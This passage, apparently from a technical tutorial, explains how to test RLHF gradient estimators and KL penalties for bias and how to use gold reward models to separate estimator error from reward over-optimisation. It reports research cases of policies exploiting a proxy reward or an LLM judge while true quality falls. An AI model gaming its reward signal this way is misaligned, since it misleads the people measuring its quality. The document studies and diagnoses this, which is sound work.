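| k2 in the loss, token by token | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| k3 in the loss, token by token | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.011 | −0.017 |

The token-by-token k2 estimator gives the exact gradient with respect to b, but its gradient with respect to a is 22% too small because it omits the first token's effect on later divergence. A test that used only one token or checked only b would have missed the error.

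You can test training code this way by computing the update it makes for each sequence, multiplying it by the sequence's probability and adding up the results. The total should match the exact gradient up to rounding error. If the code has to draw its own samples, the average over many batches should lie within about three standard errors of the exact gradient, and the gap should roughly halve when the number of sequences quadruples. With 200,000 sequences, the standard error for token-by-token k2 in this example is 0.0003, so its error of 0.028 is far too large to be sampling noise.

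A toy problem can reveal a gradient estimator's bias only if it includes the conditions that cause it. The policy must differ from the reference, because every KL gradient is zero when they are equal. Straight-through gradients need a curved reward, since a linear one can hide their error. For GRPO, the calculation must cover whole groups, and three-token sequences have 4,096 possible groups of four. Clipping has no effect unless the samples come from an older policy. Even a toy problem that meets all these conditions can't reveal a mismatch between the programs that sample from the real model and train it.

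### Training towards a known optimum

Training on a small problem with a known answer lets you check directly whether the policy ends up where it should. Tang and Munos used a policy that chooses among 100 outputs, each with its own logit. They drew the reference policy's logits and the rewards from standard normal distributions, started the policy at the reference, and trained it with four samples per update and a step size of 1. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

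The optimum is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so you can calculate KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt) throughout training. Multiplying this divergence by β gives exactly how far the objective is below its maximum. For example, using k3 in the loss raised the probability of the 1% answer to 51%, when the optimum was 7%. The divergence is then 0.70, so at β = 0.5 the objective is 0.35 below its maximum.

Sampling noise can keep training from settling exactly on the optimum even when the estimator is unbiased, so an estimator passes if the final distance to the optimum keeps shrinking as the number of samples per update grows. Tang and Munos compared 4, 16 and 64 samples. The distance fell for the unbiased estimators but levelled off when k3 was used in the loss. The policy trained with k3 did keep getting closer to the *forward*-KL optimum, which confirmed that training was following the forward-KL objective. A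 developer can use the same test to check a derivation of an estimator's implied objective.

A quicker variant sets the reward to zero and starts the policy away from the reference. A working penalty should bring it back. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose instead, probably because the updates were pure noise and the policy drifted. With k3 in the loss, the policy passes the test because both KL directions are smallest at the reference, though it returns more slowly. The variant therefore detects a missing penalty but is little help in detecting a wrong one.

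For the full test, β must be small enough to put the optimum well away from the reference, because the two KL directions nearly agree close to the reference. A table of independent logits also can't reveal some biases, because it has no later tokens and no prompts that compete for the same parameters. When prompts do compete, dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes the end point. Adding a second token, and a second prompt that shares a parameter with the first, covers both cases.

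### Perturbing the real model

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, tested straight-through gradients on the networks they were training. One network saw a picture and described it in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. A second network had to pick that picture out of 128. The test moves the parameters a small distance ε forwards and backwards along a direction d and measures how the objective changes:

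[ J(θ + εd) − J(θ − εd) ] / (2ε) ≈ d · ∇J(θ).

This needs only sampled outputs and their scores, so a fault in the gradient code cannot affect the measured slope.

Both evaluations should use the same prompts and the same Gumbel noise, so that most outputs are identical and their rewards cancel. For the two-answer policy at p = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, with rewards of 1 and 0, only 3.2% of samples differ between the two evaluations. The standard deviation per sample is 0.88 with shared noise and 2.8 with separate noise, so sharing cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of ten. At ε = 0.01 the reduction is a factor of a hundred, but the standard deviation with shared noise rises to 2.8 because each sample that differs counts ten times as much. A smaller ε therefore makes the formula more accurate but the measurement noisier. Sharing helps less in long texts because one changed token can change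 everything after it.

Havrylov and Titov took d from the straight-through update and checked whether the slope was positive, which means that a small enough step improves the objective. After 400 updates, it was positive in more than 99% of cases. This is a weak test. In the two-output example, a straight-through run that starts at p = 0.9 passes this test at every step until it stops at p = 0.45, although the best policy has p = 0. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments, REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates as straight-through, yet it led to more successful communication when messages were one symbol long. They suggest that lack of bias mattered more than low variance in this easier setting.

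A stricter test compares sizes as well as signs. If the estimator is unbiased, the measured slope should equal the inner product of d and the estimator's average update, within the combined standard error. The average and d must come from different batches, since reusing one batch would count its noise as signal.

The choice of d matters because each test covers only one direction, and a random direction in a model with billions of parameters will almost certainly miss the bias. To choose between two estimators, one can use the difference between their average updates as d. The estimators differ most along that direction, and the measured slope shows which is closer to correct there.

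### Measuring the gradient where training stopped

A score-function gradient can check whether a finished run reached a stationary policy of the stated objective. Freeze the final policy, sample fresh outputs from it, and average

( r(y) − β log[ π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ] − baseline ) · d · ∇log π_θ(y)

over whole outputs, with no clipping, normalisation or truncation. The baseline for each output can be the average penalised reward of the others. If the result is clearly different from zero, the run did not reach the stated optimum.

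How many samples this takes depends on the size of the slope that matters. If single samples have standard deviation s, the average of N samples has a standard error of s/√N. For a slope of size b to equal two standard errors,

N = (2s/b)².

With s = 1, detecting a bias of 0.02 takes at least 10,000 samples, and detecting 0.01 takes at least 40,000. If the true slope is 0.02, an estimate from 10,000 samples exceeds two standard errors only half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Detecting that slope four times out of five takes about 20,000 samples. By the shift formula in the second section, a slope of this size matters most in directions where the objective is flat.

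The length of the averaged gradient is a poor substitute for the slope along a fixed direction d. With a million parameters and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, an average over 10,000 samples has a length of about 10 even when the exact gradient is zero. It is better to choose d beforehand, for example as the direction from this run's end point to that of a run with another estimator. A positive slope along d means that moving towards the other end point would improve the objective, at least at first.

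A non-zero slope can mean that the estimator is biased or that the run stopped too early. Measuring the training code's average update at the same checkpoint helps tell these apart. If that update is close to zero while the score-function gradient is not, the run has converged under a biased estimator. If both point the same way and are clearly non-zero, the run needs more steps. A high learning rate can also keep the policy fluctuating around the point it has converged to, and lowering the rate for a while before measuring reduces this effect.

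A slope near zero doesn't prove that training succeeded. A nearly deterministic policy has small gradients everywhere, and a good output that never appears in 10,000 samples contributes nothing to the average.

The reward model may also be wrong at a point where the gradient is exactly zero. In their work on gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. The gradient norm rose just as the policy learned to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed. Rapid growth late in a run is therefore a reason to inspect the reward model. A small gradient is not a reason to trust it, because Ackermann and colleagues do not show that the proxy is correct where it is flat.

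### Gold reward models

None of these tests measures the quality of the outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard method for studying the gap between proxy reward and quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and check the policy's gold score at any point.

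They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL from the original policy is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

d · (α − c · d) for best-of-n and d · (α − c · log d) for PPO,

where α and c are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

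PPO reached the same score as best-of-n only at a much higher KL. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how strongly different algorithms have optimised, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping, although the paper notes that this could depend on the settings. PPO also has an implicit penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π_θ), the distance from a recent copy of the policy, which slows the drift away from the original policy. The paper has no explanation for why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. One possibility is that a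 comparison at equal KL makes the more efficient optimiser look worse, as it can for reward backpropagation.

In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) have since worked out the form of the implicit penalty. PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as a KL-penalised objective whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient depends on the probability ratio and the advantage, and it jumps at the edge of the clip range. On five simulated control tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves. Those tasks had no learned reward model, so the effect on over-optimisation remains unexplained.

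The most recent update of the gold-reward experiments asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data are the limit and a larger KL budget does not raise the bound.

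Experiments on how the results depend on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because a plain log M fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Both shapes imply that reward models improve slowly with data. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, so they don't show whether a trained policy follows the same law.

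### Telling estimator bias from reward-model error

The reweighting that Aouad and colleagues used is also a good diagnostic, because it shows approximately where an exact gradient would have led without computing any gradients. The method samples many responses to each prompt from the reference policy and weights each one in proportion to exp(r(y)/β). The weighted average of any score estimates its value under the optimal policy for that β. Repeating this for a range of β values estimates the highest proxy reward possible at each KL. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt, which limits the KL to log 8,192, or about 9. The estimates become unreliable well before that limit, because a few responses receive most of the weight.

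Measuring the quality of the same responses independently, with human ratings, a gold model, or a second reward model trained on different comparisons, shows the effect of the reward model's errors alone. If quality falls as the proxy reward rises, a better estimator will not fix the problem.

Then train with two estimators, keeping the batch size, learning rate and reward model the same, and plot the proxy reward and the independent measure against KL for both runs. The plots can differ in several ways:

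- **Both runs follow the same curves but end at different KLs.** The estimators enforce penalties of different strengths. The slope of the optimal proxy curve at any point equals the β that would lead there, so it gives the effective β of a run that ends on the curve. In the 1% example, k3 in the loss ends where the slope is 0.22, less than half of the intended 0.5.
- **One run has a lower proxy reward at the same KL.** Its updates are spending KL on changes that do not raise the reward, because of either bias or noise. A larger batch reduces the gap only if noise is the cause.
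- **Quality peaks and falls at the same proxy reward in both runs.** The reward model is the likely cause, since the estimator made no difference.
- **Quality differs at the same proxy reward.** The estimators have led to different kinds of output, and one kind exploits the reward model more. A plot of quality against proxy reward shows this most clearly.

A KL value without these curves is weak evidence of whether a run is healthy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at KL values where its models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters had not collapsed.

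The quality measure also needs enough samples. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with two responses to each of 512 prompts and a gold model that agreed with 75.2% of held-out preference labels. A win rate near 50% then has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how similar the two responses to each prompt are. The win rates of two runs would have to differ by 4 to 6 points to exceed two standard errors, although comparing the runs prompt by prompt can lower this threshold. Random seeds add further variation, so each estimator needs several runs.

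A gold model can also make the same mistakes as the proxy, especially if both learned from similar text. Gao and colleagues note that their method doesn't capture differences between the labels and what people want. A small set of human ratings at the last few checkpoints is therefore worth collecting.

### From symptom to test

Relaxed samples need an extra check, because the training score comes from blended tokens. When Havrylov and Titov trained with blended messages and then required discrete ones, the success rate dropped by up to 20%. The table lists this and other common symptoms, each with the test that best distinguishes the likely cause from the alternatives.

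| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing β has no effect on the KL | k1 in the loss, or a setting that leaves the penalty switched off | Set the reward to zero and start away from the reference; a working penalty lowers the KL |
| The policy moves much further than β should allow | k3 in the loss, or rewards divided by their standard deviation when the penalty is not | Compare β with the slope of the optimal proxy curve at the final KL |
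| Sudden collapse | k3 in the reward; otherwise stale samples or a mismatch between sampler and trainer | Enumerate the tiny model; if the code passes, restart from before the collapse with fresh samples and the sampler's own probabilities |
| High proxy reward but poor quality | Reward-model error, often made worse by a weak penalty | Check whether quality also falls under best-of-n or reweighted reference samples |
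| Good relaxed score but poor sampled score | The reward model overrates blended tokens | Score the same checkpoint at lower temperatures; the gap should close |
| The reward levels off early | Estimator bias, or nearly equal scores for all likely outputs | Compare the score-function gradient with the code's average update at that checkpoint, and check the spread of the scores |
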